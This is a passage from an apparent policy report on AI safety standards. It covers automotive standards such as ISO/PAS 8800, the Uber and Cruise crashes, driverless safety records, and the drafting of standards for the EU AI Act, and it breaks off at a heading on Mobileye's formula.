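The case for end-to-end learning is that engineers also lose information when they divide up the task. A perception component might report a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone, because nobody thought to include it. A single network can learn to use such cues. Salay and colleagues argued that "pedestrian" has no complete specification, and there may be no complete specification of what a planner needs to know about one either. Their objection to end-to-end learning is strong on what assessors can check, but it doesn't show that end-to-end cars drive less safely.

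Carmakers adopted end-to-end learning without waiting for the standards committees. In early 2024, Tesla reported in the release notes for version 12 of its driver assistance software that a single end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The driver still had to supervise it. How widely carmakers use end-to-end learning in 2026 depends partly on the definition, because companies also apply the term to separate perception and planning networks that they train together. That design is easier to assess because engineers can still inspect what passes between the networks.

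The standards allow end-to-end learning but don't fit it well. UL 4600 does not mandate any technology, and ISO/PAS 8800 is open to any AI method. Yet to support UL 4600's claim about perception, developers need the rate at which the system misses objects, and a network that outputs only steering and braking doesn't output the objects it detects. Developers can add an output that lists pedestrians, but they must then show that the network uses the same information to drive. ISO/TS 5083, the specification for automated driving, also treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation.

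Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, offer one way around this. They worked at the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving systems. They consider such a system difficult to justify by standards alone because no validated standards for it exist. They cannot divide the network into parts with separate jobs, so they organise their safety case by phase of work, covering requirements, testing and the period after release. In each phase they consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment, a scheme borrowed from factory quality control. They also record counterarguments, which the developer must answer or accept as remaining risk.

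This helps a company notice missing evidence, such as a test that nobody planned. It cannot restore the ability to locate a failure in one component and assess that component again, which Salay and colleagues wanted from an architecture. It also cannot replace multiplying the failure rates of independent sensors, so the developer of an end-to-end system needs either far more evidence from driving or simulation, or a separate safeguard around the network, such as Salay and colleagues' "safety envelope".

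Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers software units, addresses the missing components in only about three pages of the draft. ISO 26262 calls for testing software unit by unit, so developers have to decide whether a unit is a layer, a group of layers or the whole network. If they treat an entire end-to-end network as one unit, the unit test becomes a test of the car's driving, and there is little left to check at the lower levels of the V-model. Annex F is informative, so it cannot require developers to choose a smaller unit.

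## How long did the standards take, and what was on the road meanwhile?

Companies often used learned components on the road before the committees had finished their guidance on them. Tesla, for example, put an end-to-end network into customers' cars some months before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800.

| Document | Published | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, first edition | November 2011 | Replaced by the second edition |
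| ISO 26262, second edition | December 2018 | Current, under revision |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | January 2019 | Withdrawn in June 2022 |
| UL 4600, first edition | April 2020 | Later editions in 2022 and 2023 |
| ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020 | Replaced by ISO/TS 5083 |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Current; experts began studying a working draft of the next edition in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 13 December 2024 (project registered 10 September 2021, late draft August 2024) | Current; work on its replacement registered in October 2026 |
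| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Current; revision registered in December 2025 |
| ISO 26262, third edition | Not yet | Comments on the second working draft closed in March 2026 |

ISO/TR 4804 was a Technical Report on automated driving that grew out of an industry paper. ISO took almost four and a half years to replace it with a Technical Specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). The new document covers Levels 3 and 4 and, unlike the report, contains requirements. A developer has to define risk acceptance criteria, derive safety requirements from them and build a safety case for the whole automated driving system. ISO/PAS 8800 names this document as another place for analysing the vehicle's risk. But ISO presents the methods for setting and using a numerical criterion as "example solutions" and puts the details in informative annexes. The annexes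 fill more than 110 pages, against fewer than 40 for the main text. A company can therefore find a method there for breaking down its target, which Werling and colleagues had found lacking in the other standards, but it is not required to use that method.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is moving slowly. DIN dates the start of the project to October 2024. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a vendor's forecast, put publication no earlier than 2027 and listed AI among the topics to update. The committee was still on working drafts in 2026, with a committee draft and at least one international vote to come, so 2027 now looks optimistic. The ISO working draft still covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Unless that changes, developers will still need ISO 21448 alongside ISO 26262.

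### Nine years before the project, 39 months in it

Spanfelner and colleagues described the problem in 2012. ISO registered the project for ISO/PAS 8800 in September 2021 and published the document 39 months later. About three-quarters of the time between that first description and publication passed before ISO registered the project.

Counting from 2012 may be a little unfair to the standards bodies, because few cars then relied on neural networks. If we count from Salay and colleagues' 2017 analysis instead, drafting began after about four years and took a little over three. Either way, faster drafting alone would not have eliminated the delay.

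Two causes of the wait have some support in the public record. One is that the committee dealt with functional insufficiencies in general first. It had a separate SOTIF draft by February 2017 but did not finish the full standard until June 2022, and it put its early guidance on machine learning in annexes. The proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO circulated for comment was partly a plan to harmonise the annexes of ISO 21448 and ISO/TR 4804 and to fill the gaps in ISO 26262. The guidance was still scattered after the project started. In March 2023, *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) listed three automotive documents that dealt with the subject, two of them only in an annex.

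The other cause is that the methods were not ready, as Salay and Czarnecki found in 2018. A committee that started then would probably have had to choose between vague requirements and untested ones. Nothing public shows whether a company or a country opposed an earlier start.

The PAS took 39 months, which is slow for a type of document meant to meet an urgent need. An older ISO planning guide gives three years as the default for a full International Standard. The committee spent the first 35 months writing, commenting and reaching agreement. The final vote fell in the last four months, between the late draft of 6 August 2024 and publication. The proposal also called for building on ISO/IEC TR 5469, the cross-industry report, which was not published until January 2024. This may have delayed the PAS, although no public document says so.

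### What will replace ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's catalogue lists ISO/PAS 8800 at stage 90.92, which means "to be revised". The Serbian standards body's copy of the ISO record dates that stage to 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication.

The committee then changed its mind about what type of document to publish. On the same day in February, it proposed a second PAS in two parts, according to a list of new projects from ISO (2026). In early March, ISO received a proposal for a full International Standard instead, and by mid-March the plan recorded in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* had been abandoned. ISO registered the first two parts of the full standard, ISO 8800, on 7 October.

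ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements and an AI safety lifecycle for any AI technology. Later parts can then add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and applications. This is a sensible way to organise a subject whose parts change at different speeds, but a team training a neural network may have to wait longest for the part it needs most. In June 2026, ISO experts began a companion report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, which might help in the meantime.

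At the default pace of three years, the first two parts would appear in October 2029. The PAS expires around the end of 2030, so the committee would have about a year to spare. It also needs more agreement this time, because a full standard has to pass a stricter vote than a PAS.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The crash happened ten months before ISO published ISO/PAS 21448.

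The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. The designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

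With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point because it was worried about false alarms and wanted time to verify the hazard or let the driver take over. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limit Uber had set, so it began to slow gently and sounded an alert to the driver, who had been looking at her phone.

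In ISO 21448's terms, the software had a functional insufficiency, a person crossing mid-block triggered it, and the safety driver failed to correct the error. Nothing malfunctioned. The pause also shows how much depends on which error developers worry about. Uber had guarded against needless braking, the main concern in the 2019 SOTIF document's examples, but this left the car less protected against failing to brake when it should.

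The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

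An earlier standard might not have helped. A systematic search for triggering conditions should have turned up a scenario as ordinary as a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to systems in series production cars, and this was a prototype. Even ISO/TS 5083, which came seven years later, doesn't cover safety during development activities. A company without a safety manager also seems unlikely to have followed a voluntary document carefully.

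Volvo had built the car with a series production automatic emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigation. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The second case involved a commercial robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

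Cruise's lawyers hired the consultancy Exponent, whose engineers found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to get out of traffic after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was because it had run someone over.

Pulling over normally brings a car to a low-risk state. The SOTIF check before release is meant to show that the car can reach such a state, but it is only as good as the list of situations in which somebody has considered whether pulling over is safe. Here again, the failure came from a combination of events that the designers had handled badly, not from a malfunctioning part.

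Cruise's conduct afterwards did at least as much damage to the company. California suspended its permits on 24 October, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, three days before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800.

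An outside body can check after release whether a safety case still holds only if the company reports honestly to it.

### Driverless services by 2026

Other companies kept expanding. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and in February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. In October 2025, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week, mostly in China. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035.

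Waymo has published the most detailed safety record. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates on comparable roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 91%. In a joint study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

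The company's researchers were involved in all of this work, and choosing the human benchmark takes judgement. But the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, and the insurance claims provide a partly independent check. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so 127 million miles is too few to establish a difference.

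The record also has gaps of the kind ISO 21448 addresses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars made this mistake even though a stopped school bus is a known scenario with its own traffic law.

ISO/TS 5083 would not automatically apply to these fleets, because it exempts any automated driving system that was already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025. ISO 26262 has a similar exemption, but the ISO/TS 5083 exemption covers the systems used in the industry's first large driverless services.

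### What regulators did with the standards

Regulators have mostly adopted the approach of the standards without making the documents themselves compulsory.

**European Union.** In August 2022, the European Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which allows authorities to approve fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it covered vehicles made in small series (for cars, up to 1,500 of a type per year). Manufacturers need a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. Authorities audit this system, examine the safety concept and carry out tests. Following the ISO standards does not guarantee approval.

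The regulation goes further than ISO on numbers, with an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). By the rule of three, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure from driving alone. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take nearly seven years to accumulate those hours. The limit is therefore useful mainly as a target for a safety argument that also draws on simulation and component tests.

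On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving. One is UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026), for countries that use type approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times, but a Global Technical Regulation isn't binding until it passes into national law.

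The UN rules cover much of the same ground as UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083. A summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, the same test that ISO 26262 uses. Each vehicle must store data about its automated driving.

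As late as March 2026, the drafts of the rules still had unsettled provisions in square brackets, according to UNECE session reports. The final changes affected the requirements on data recording and on what a car does when it can't continue driving. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

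ISO had tried to involve the UN regulators early. In a document dated 24 September 2021, two weeks after the ISO/PAS 8800 project was registered, it presented the project to their working party on automated vehicles. ISO (2021) records that the regulators agreed to hear updates. By August 2026, a separate UN group on AI in vehicles had a draft that lists AI risks from specification to operation and takes practices for managing them from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The practices are illustrative, so a manufacturer could choose others.

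**United States.** Federal policy has relied more on voluntary guidance and crash reports. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended making these compulsory for companies that test on public roads. NHTSA instead asked for comments in 2020 on a possible safety framework, and discussed ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as sources for it. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Cruise later got into trouble under that order. A national programme proposed in January 2025, with independent assessments of safety cases, would also be voluntary. A UN official quoted by Xinhua says the United States has endorsed the new Global Technical Regulation, but endorsement alone does not change what manufacturers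 have to do.

### Did following the standards reduce harm?

No published study shows that following ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800 reduced deaths or injuries. Such a study would be hard to do. Researchers can measure the effect of automatic emergency braking by comparing otherwise similar cars with and without it, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that it roughly halves rear-end crashes. Manufacturers do not publish which models they developed to ISO 26262, so researchers cannot readily make the same comparison for the standard. Many manufacturers also adopted it over the same few years, while adding emergency braking and other equipment that prevents crashes. Police reports seldom identify an electronic fault as the cause of a crash, either.

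Cars already in development in November 2011 were exempt from the first edition, so a researcher with access to manufacturers' records could partly avoid these problems by comparing safety recalls for electronic systems developed just before and just after that date. The comparison would be imperfect because newer cars contain more software, but it would be better than anything now available.

Waymo's safety record is good evidence about its cars, but it does not show that the standards work. The company was carrying passengers without a driver before ISO published ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 or ISO/PAS 8800, and its results reflect its sensors, maps, data, testing and choice of cities as well as any standard it used. The Uber and Cruise crashes likewise do not show that the standards fail, since nobody has established that either company followed them in full.

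The remaining argument for the standards is that engineers who look for hazards systematically should find more of them than engineers who don't. The omission of the pedestrian from Uber's design makes this easy to believe, but it gives little indication of how much risk a particular standard removes, or whether a cheaper process would remove as much. It is also too early to judge ISO/PAS 8800, because a new car model takes several years to develop and few vehicles designed under the document from the start can have reached customers by late 2026. The committee will probably have to write much of ISO 8800 before crash data can show whether ISO/PAS 8800 worked.

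## How are the standards for the EU AI Act being written?

The automotive committee could spend 39 months on ISO/PAS 8800 because no law depended on it. JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the EU AI Act, had until August 2026, when the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. These systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. By that August, the committee had finished one of the standards the European Commission had ordered, and the Commission had not yet cited it.

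### Two requests

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Danish standards body provides the secretariat. One working group coordinates, and four others draft standards on operations, engineering, societal questions and cybersecurity.

The Commission sent its first standardisation request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared. It asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements). JTC 21 had until April 2025 to write them.

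In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced its standardisation request on 23 June 2025, after the first deadline had passed. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), keeps the ten areas but aligns them with the Act as adopted.

The new deadline is puzzling. The decision sets it at 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision itself, even though it allows two months just for updating the work programme. In September 2025, the committee's secretariat told national governments that the deadline was August 2026, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee missed the 2025 date for every standard and the 2026 date for nearly all of them.

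Even standards delivered in August 2026 would have come too late to help companies much, because the Commission still had to assess each one and companies needed time to apply it. The European Union has since postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late.

### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission described the review in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

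The level of detail is probably the hardest of these to settle. The request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods" where applicable. A clause requiring the provider of a hiring system to test "adequately" for bias would not meet that requirement, because two assessors could disagree about whether the provider had complied. But the same standard has to work for software that marks exams or helps run a power grid, and a precise test for one may be useless for another. In ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive committee left such details to developers. JTC 21 has less freedom to do this, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard it finds too vague.

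The standards also have to fit together, because the Commission wants one system rather than ten separate standards. The draft on risk management shows how easily this can go wrong. Its list of essential references, dated May 2026, includes Part 1 of the "AI trustworthiness framework", which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the committee had split that document into three and Part 1 covered only logging, so a provider following the reference would no longer find anything there about human oversight.

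The request requires each standard to separate the clauses that a company needs for legal compliance from those it doesn't, and to make clear whom the standard applies to. The committee was still working on this for risk management ten months after the review, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce.

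In November 2025, Commission officials said they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This adds a step, but it should prevent the committee from finishing a standard that the Commission then rejects. The draft cybersecurity standard went through such a review in late 2025, and the Commission asked for so many improvements that the drafters began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise".

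### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Adopting an existing international standard would have saved time. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how to set up a management system for AI, and Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission's standardisation request allows European standards to build on ISO and IEC documents, but only if these are compatible with the Act's definitions and purpose.

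The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the overall objective of its management system differ from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's goals. In the Act, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

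Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Each year 10,000 qualified people over 50 apply through it, and it rejects 500 of them because of their age. Few rejected applicants learn why, so the company expects one lawsuit a year, costing €50,000. Retraining the software would cost €300,000.

The risk to the company is a modest expense that it can insure against or accept, but the risk to applicants is that one qualified older person in twenty loses a fair chance at a job, and the company's insurance does nothing for them. Conversely, if a competitor stole the ranking algorithm, the company might lose half its customers without any applicant being worse off.

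ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI systems for society and for individuals, such as applicants, and to consider the results in its own risk assessment. A conscientious company could follow the standard and treat applicants well, but a company could also follow it while putting its own objectives first. A regulator needs a standard that rules this out.

Because of the ruling, JTC 21 had to write a separate standard for Article 17. The committee has also put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard, in an enquiry that ended in February 2026. Companies can therefore use both, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything the Act requires of a company's quality management.

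### Why the work took so long

The committee's secretariat told the governments that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, which overlaps with the secretariat's explanation. About 200 people registered for that meeting, but even in a large committee, few people may know both how to measure bias in a dataset and how to write a testable requirement.

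The changing law probably contributed too, because the committee worked from a request based on the proposed Act until well after the Act was final. Disagreement is harder to measure from outside, but there was certainly some over the drafts that reached an internal ballot. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports a "substantial number of comments" on two drafts in June 2025. That December, the group working on risk management was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft.

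The draft on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, matured first, followed by the draft on risk management, another process standard. In December 2025, the committee still had no working draft on datasets or bias, and the dataset project needed more contributions. Standards on these subjects have to specify what to measure and how. The automotive committees also found it easier to agree on a process than on how much data is enough, so more meetings alone would probably not have solved the problem.

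### The emergency measures of October 2025

By autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC had decided that the ordinary procedure was too slow. On 30 September, their Technical Board, which oversees the whole standards programme, postponed any new JTC 21 project that did not directly serve the Commission's request, and it went further in mid-October.

It asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

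The Board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft directly if the vote at the public enquiry was positive, skipping the second, formal vote that national bodies normally hold on the revised text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication.

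Suppose the draft on bias prescribes a statistical test that gives meaningless results for an employer with twenty applicants. One country's experts notice this during the enquiry, but most countries vote for the draft. Normally the working group could correct the test before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, the published standard would include the faulty test, and providers might use it for a year or more while the committee prepared the next version.

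*European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported strong opposition from the specialists writing the standards, some of whom considered the decision a breach of the bodies' own rules. The next day, the leaders of several of the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to reinstate the consensus process. They considered drafting by handpicked experts contrary to the internal rules and to the core principles of standardisation, according to the summary of their letter in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (MLex, 2025).

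CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The working groups would still see every draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, the committee's chair also took the experts' concerns into account when drawing up a plan for carrying out the measures.

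The reply is reasonable about the small drafting group, because somebody has to write the first complete text and two hundred people can't do it together. But a working group that receives a text for "final comments" has less power than one that has to agree to it, and the reply does not really address this.

The shortcut after the enquiry is harder to defend. ISO's rules also let a committee skip the last vote, but normally only when the enquiry has led to no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC proposed to skip the vote by leaving the technical changes out. Leaving them out to save time might be acceptable for a purely voluntary standard, but an error matters more in these standards because they can give a company a legal presumption that its product is lawful. The Commission's assessment is a safeguard, but the Commission checks a standard against the law and may not catch a statistical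 mistake.

The measures did not produce quick results. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, and the committee planned to send two trustworthiness drafts to enquiry in January and February. In July, the drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias were still unpublished. They might have been later without the measures, so the delay is only weak evidence that the small group was a bad idea.

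### The first cited standard

The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Board began the meeting that adopted the emergency measures. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. iTeh's catalogue of standards records a formal vote that closed on 11 June, so CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have used the shortcut for this standard.

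They approved the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The citation came exactly a year after the working group's agreement.

The standard applies to every sector and covers how AI providers govern their work, control each stage of a system's life and document what they do. The request also relies on it for much of the technical documentation the Act requires, since no separate standard covers that documentation.

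EN 18286 helps the company with the hiring software show that it has procedures for testing, keeping records and dealing with complaints. It does not tell the company how to measure discrimination against older applicants or how much is too much, so a company can have excellent procedures and still have a poor product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstated the standard's effect when it announced that the standard "changes everything".

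The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity that comes with citation as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. Quality management falls outside that range, in Article 17. But the Commission has also discussed the presumption in connection with Article 17, and CEN and CENELEC advertise the standard as a clearer route to complying with it. A provider should therefore check the decision, including any restrictions, and the annex that links each clause to the Act before assuming that the standard covers a particular duty.

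### What the risk management draft requires

The standard on risk management is closer to what the automotive committees do. JTC 21 had hoped to finish the draft, prEN 18228, in mid-December 2025. The version for public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026.

The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to property or the environment when this can affect people's health, safety or rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which avoids the problem that ruled out ISO/IEC 42001.

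The process resembles the one for medical devices in ISO 14971, from which the draft also takes some of its vocabulary. For the hiring software, it might work like this:

1. Top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider derives objective criteria from it. The company might decide that the rejection rates for equally qualified older and younger applicants may differ by at most two percentage points. It also writes a risk management plan, makes sure that its staff are competent and opens a file for the records.
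2. The provider describes the intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. The company may intend recruiters to read the ranking critically, but some employers will reject everyone below a certain rank without looking.
3. It identifies hazards and works out how they could lead to harm. Here the hazard might be training data from firms that hired few older people. When an employer uses the software for a job that many older people want, qualified applicants end up near the bottom of the list and lose a fair chance.
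4. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria.
5. It tests the system according to a written plan, which can include temporary tests under real conditions. The company might run the software alongside human recruiters and compare their choices.
6. It reduces the risks that are too high, following an order of preference. Article 9 of the Act puts changes to the design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The company should therefore try to correct the training data before it resorts to a warning in the manual. It then verifies the measures and evaluates the risk that remains.
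7. It judges all the remaining risks together and reviews whether it has carried out the process properly.
8. It collects information before and after the product goes on sale, reviews it and acts on it. If customers' data show that the gap between older and younger applicants has grown to five points, the company has to deal with it.

An engineer who knows ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 would find most of this familiar. But foreseeable misuse in prEN 18228 can be intentional, whereas ISO 21448 leaves out deliberate tampering. The car safety experts were also divided over whether to limit the risk from each hazard or the total risk, and the draft requires providers to have criteria for both.

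A limit on the total may be difficult to apply. Deaths of pedestrians and passengers can be added up, but the hiring software might discriminate against some applicants and leak the medical history of others, and there is no obvious unit for measuring both harms. An annex discusses how to set acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative.

The draft requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company in the example chose two percentage points, and a competitor might choose ten. Each would have to support its choice with evidence and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as accepted good practice, not the latest research. This limits a provider's freedom where an industry has established practice. There is much less established practice for bias in hiring software,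 so companies' criteria could differ greatly until the standards on data and bias are ready.

To save time, the committee also set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of AI risks, which the working group planned to return to in 2026 as a separate project. A catalogue would be useful in the third step, where an inexperienced provider is most likely to overlook a hazard.

### The remaining drafts

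JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so the public record consists mostly of newsletters and catalogues. This confidentiality prompted the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The table combines the ETUC newsletters with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards body.

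| Subject | Document | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, July 2026 |
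| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026, after the redrafting that began in late 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft, July 2026; the committee had planned an enquiry by February |

A general standard on accuracy and robustness is missing from the July overview. In December 2025 it was Part 2 of the trustworthiness framework, but Part 2 now covers transparency. The overview lists only major projects, so the committee may not have abandoned the subject. The international committee on AI is working on ways to evaluate language software and on the robustness of neural networks, and JTC 21 follows both projects.

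The gap matters because accuracy is one of the ten areas in the request, which defines it broadly as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. For hiring software, that would mean finding suitable candidates. A model that reproduces 95% of past hiring decisions has high statistical accuracy, but it may choose unsuitable candidates if those decisions were poor. The request also calls for the standards to cover systems that keep learning after they go on sale, which ISO/IEC's 2024 report on functional safety and AI mostly excluded.

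The Commission can write common specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

If prEN 18228 takes as long as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around May 2027. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would have to extend the request or replace it a second time.

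## How much do companies shape the standards?

Companies sit on every committee described so far, and they often supply the text that a committee starts from. Critics add that the resulting standards serve companies at the public's expense. Membership lists are enough to show that companies take part. Showing that a company supplied text requires comparing a company document with the finished standard, which outsiders can do when both are public. The critics' claim is much harder to prove, because a clause that suits companies may also be the best anyone knew how to write.

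### From eleven companies to ISO

In July 2019, eleven companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a paper of more than 150 pages on designing and testing cars at Levels 3 and 4. Five were carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen), and the others were Aptiv, Baidu, Continental, HERE, Infineon and Intel. No regulator, insurer or consumer group helped write it. In December 2020, ISO published ISO/TR 4804, which was developed from the paper.

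Much of the paper's structure survived in the ISO report. Both documents start from safety principles drawn from existing guidelines and derive the capabilities a car needs, such as noticing that it is about to leave its operational design domain. They then assign these capabilities to parts of the system and discuss how to verify and validate the result. The companies' appendix on deep neural networks also has a counterpart in an annex to the report. The proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 included harmonising that annex with the one in ISO 21448, so the companies' appendix provided some of the groundwork for today's guidance on learned components.

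So companies clearly supplied text. An existing draft probably also explains much of the speed, given that ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months.

It is less clear whether the companies gained at the public's expense. A Technical Report cannot impose requirements, so at first they got little more than ISO's name on their approach. The report's successor, ISO/TS 5083, contains requirements but lets developers choose their risk criterion. The companies can therefore keep the positive risk balance they favoured, but other developers don't have to use it.

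One provision of ISO/TS 5083 does look convenient for the companies that wrote the paper. It exempts automated driving systems already in operation or under development, and several of those companies had such systems. But few engineers would want to redo a nearly finished design to meet a new standard. The exemption would be better evidence of undue influence if the minutes showed that the committee had rejected a proposal for a shorter one.

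### Mobileye's formula

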